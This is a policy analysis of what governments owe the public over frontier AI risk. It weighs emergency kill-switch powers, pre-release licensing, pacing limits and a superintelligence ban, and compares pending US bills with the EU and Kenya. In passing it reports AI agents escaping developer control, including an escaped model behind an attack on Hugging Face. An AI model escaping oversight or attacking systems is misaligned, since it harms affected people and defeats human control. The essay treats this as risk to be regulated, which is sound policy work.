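An emergency power to order a company to suspend a model that has become dangerous is of little use unless somebody is monitoring the models. House members proposed such a power in July 2026, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, and Senator John Kennedy prepared his own "kill switch" bill in September. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the power in the July FRONTIER Act would cover models that a company uses only internally. It would therefore have covered the main model in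 the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI noticed the attack too late for an official to order a halt.

A mistaken order to take a model offline could be expensive. If the order lasted two weeks and cost the developer and its customers $100 million a day, the total loss would be $1.4 billion. That loss would be justified only if the halt reduced the chance of a disaster that kills a million people by at least about 1 in 10,000. Legislators therefore have to choose carefully what triggers an order.

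Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that these limits might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The word "imminent" is a particular problem because a terrorist might need months to grow a pathogen, so a court could find that a model that provided excellent instructions posed no imminent risk.

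An emergency power to make a company switch off escaped AI agents imposes little burden until a government uses it. A government that has seen agents escape and still lacks that power is hard to defend.

Approval before release is much more restrictive. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced in December 2026, would require it for advanced models. Its drawbacks depend largely on how often the tests are wrong. Suppose companies submit 40 models a year and one of them is dangerous. If the test catches 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones, about four of the roughly five models it flags each year will be safe. Each false alarm delays a useful product, and the dangerous model still has a one-in-ten chance of being approved.

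Better tests would improve these numbers, but a reasonable government could prefer inspections with an emergency power to licensing based on the current ones. The lack of a licensing system is therefore weak evidence of negligence unless tests have already found a specific danger that only licensing would stop.

### Limits on the pace of development

All the measures so far deal with particular models or companies. A limit on pace is meant to give safety research time to catch up with the whole industry. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic observed that safety advocates had mostly asked for transparency because nothing stronger seemed possible (Amodei, 2026). Three months later, in September 2026, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow the growth in their models' abilities to give safety research that time.

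SB 27, a California bill that Senator Josh Becker introduced in December 2026, shows how this might work. Two of its supporters' organizations have helped to shape it. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that from April 2027 the bill would cap the share of computing power that the biggest developers could use for frontier research. It would also make them wait before using a new model to automate that research, though they could still sell the model to customers such as hospitals during the wait.

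The effect of such a wait depends on how much the new model speeds up research. Suppose a company could build its next model in four months using its newest one, which makes research twice as fast as the previous model did. If the company has to use the previous model for the first three months, the work takes five and a half months. If the newest model makes research ten times as fast, the same wait extends the work from four months to nearly seven. The rule therefore slows companies most when AI is speeding up research most, which is when people have the least time to check the results.

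These limits can postpone medical advances and may help foreign rivals. They also raise the question of who should set them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to leaving the decision to Amodei, whose company is winning the race he wants to slow. A limit that holds every company back equally protects the leader's position. This is a good reason for elected governments to set the limit rather than go without one. A government that has no limit yet isn't obviously negligent, but one that hasn't studied how to enforce a limit will be unprepared if it suddenly needs one.

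### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, according to Stanciuc's *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026). Such a ban would forbid something that doesn't exist yet, so inspectors would need a sign that a company was getting close, such as a certain amount of computing power or a system that can do AI research without people. Setting this threshold too low would deprive the public of useful models, while setting it too high might let a company cross it before anyone noticed.

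A permanent ban would also give up any medical advances from superintelligence, even if it could later be made safe. A ban that ends once developers show they can control such a system would sacrifice much less. It would still work only if every country with enough chips to build one joined and inspectors could verify compliance. A government's failure to adopt such a ban alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because the ban's success depends so much on other governments.

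### The proposals in December 2026

The three main bills in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) think the strongest is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Because Maloy is a Republican, the draft is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties.

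Amodei set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The least specific proposal is "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter in which employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on pacing.

| Proposal | Who decides | What triggers action | Can a model be blocked? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department, with licensed private evaluators | An imminent catastrophic risk | Yes | Incident channel within 180 days of enactment |
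| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department, with private evaluators | Any release of an advanced model | Yes, until approved | Before each release, once the system exists |
| SAFE AI draft | Commerce Secretary, with government evaluators inside companies | Failing federal standards, or serious and immediate danger | Yes | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |
| Amodei's plan | Government, with outside testers and evaluators inside companies | Risky training, or a much stronger new model | Yes, even during training | No start date |
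| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Left to governments | None specified | No | No start date |

The FRONTIER Act's trigger and 180-day deadline come from the July version of the bill. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it, but it still sets no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI draft is the only one of the three bills that deals directly with pace. Under it, CAISI could hold companies to limits on how fast their models' abilities grow and require them to keep people meaningfully in charge of the work. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Jacobs says it includes civil penalties as well (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

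The bill's worst feature is its delay. If Congress passed it in March 2027, most of it would not take effect until September 2028. A new agency needs time to hire people and write standards, but companies could start reporting incidents within weeks. Congress could fix this by giving each measure its own start date.

Amodei's plan is closer to the SAFE AI draft than to his own company's draft bill. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists its five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit to stop AI from improving itself without people, and pacing the frontier more broadly. Under the speed limit, developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

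CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills had not become law, while modest ones that matched what companies already did had. The study covers events only up to June 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face, so legislators may now accept stricter bills than its findings suggest.

### The United States

The federal government fails the standard of reasonable care on the least burdensome measures. No federal statute requires developers to report dangerous incidents. The government can't claim to have been unaware of the danger, since Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that he had been hearing about an existential threat to humankind for years.

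The executive has done more than Congress. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as formalizing the Trump administration's current approach to releases, and they report that a White House task force has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The charge of negligence would largely fail if evidence showed that officials already receive full incident reports and act on them, while evidence that they had read a serious warning and set it aside without acting would support a charge of recklessness. Based on what is publicly known, the lack of a licensing law or a limit on the pace of development isn't negligent, but it would be if a model repeatedly guided novices through making a pathogen in tests.

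The right to life requires a legal framework, and the European Court's list in *Budayeva* is the most detailed account of what one contains. The United States probably falls short of that list. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, compares state laws that mainly cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Informal federal approvals add little, because the rules aren't public and the next president could drop them. This conclusion would probably change if the SAFE AI draft became law, or if an authoritative ruling held that the right to life doesn't require states to regulate industries whose dangers are still uncertain.

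Due diligence towards other states is the most demanding standard for the United States, because of the developers it governs. Voluntary tests count in its favour, but the United States probably falls short as long as it can't make a company reveal a danger that could spread abroad. A record of promptly warning other governments about dangerous test results would be a strong defence.

### The European Union

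The EU passes the test of reasonable care for now, because it has binding rules and its regulator has begun to question developers about incidents. Its weakness is staffing. If a developer's report of a dangerous ability sat unread for months, the EU would be in much the same position as the French state in the asbestos cases.

The AI Act also provides most of a legal framework for protecting life. It has no general licensing system, but states may choose other methods. This assessment would change if the EU's courts decided that the exemption for research and testing covers escapes like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Commission's guidance on reporting serious incidents doesn't bind companies or courts, so the reporting duty could shrink too. The European Convention binds the EU's member states, not the EU itself, so those states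 would have to fill any gap.

Few frontier developers are based in the EU, which makes due diligence towards other states easier to show. This assessment would change if a European company published the weights of a model that had failed a safety test on biological weapons, and the authorities knew about the failure and did nothing.

### A country with no frontier developer

Kenya can't inspect a laboratory in San Francisco or stop a training run there, so it would be unfair to call it negligent for having no law on frontier training. But its officials can prepare by reading published risk reports, sharing experts with neighbouring countries, and requiring hospitals to keep offline copies of patient records. If the copies cost $50,000 per hospital, covering 40 hospitals would cost $2 million, a small price for avoiding six days without records. A government in Kenya's position meets the standard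 of reasonable care if it has considered the danger and taken cheap precautions like these, but not if it never asked what an AI attack would do to its hospitals.

The right to life requires much the same things. The UN Human Rights Committee expects countries to plan for cyberattacks, which they can do without an AI industry of their own. If it were proved that a country's main hospitals had no backup and that ministers knew, this would count heavily against the country.

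A government owes other states little as long as nobody builds or runs dangerous models on its territory. That could change quickly if a developer moved there to avoid stricter laws, or if an escaped model started running in one of the country's data centres. The country would then control something that could hurt its neighbours, and the government would need the legal power to shut the servers down.

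### When other states will not act

For many AI risks, a government's precautions are useful even if other governments take none, although governments often argue that acting alone is pointless. Suppose three countries each host a developer with a 1 percent chance per year of causing a global catastrophe, and the chances are independent. The total risk is about 3 percent per year. If one country's rules cut its own developer's risk to 0.2 percent, the total falls to about 2.2 percent. The rules would reduce the total by almost exactly as much if the other two countries had already done the same.

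The argument is stronger when rules push development abroad. If the first country's rules led the other two developers to race ahead, and each one's risk rose to 1.4 percent, the total risk would return to about 3 percent. A long pause is much more likely to cause this than incident reporting or better security. A government can therefore owe the public incident reporting and better security whatever its rivals do, but it can reasonably make a strict limit on the pace of development depend on their actions.

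Such a government still has to try to get its rivals to agree. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice held that states also have a duty to cooperate. A court might not extend this duty to AI, but a government that says it would slow down if China did should, morally, propose this to China and help work out how each side could check that the other had slowed down. In a 1969 case about the North Sea, the same court held that negotiations must be meaningful, and that they are not when a state insists on its own position without considering any change.

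A government can meet this duty even if its efforts fail, but it has to do the kind of practical work the "Pacing the Frontier" letter asks for, such as developing ways to verify how much computing power a company uses for research without exposing its secrets. Congress could also pass a limit that takes effect only when other countries adopt a similar one and inspectors can confirm it. American companies would have to slow down only if their rivals did too, and a foreign government that refused would find it harder to blame the United States for the race.
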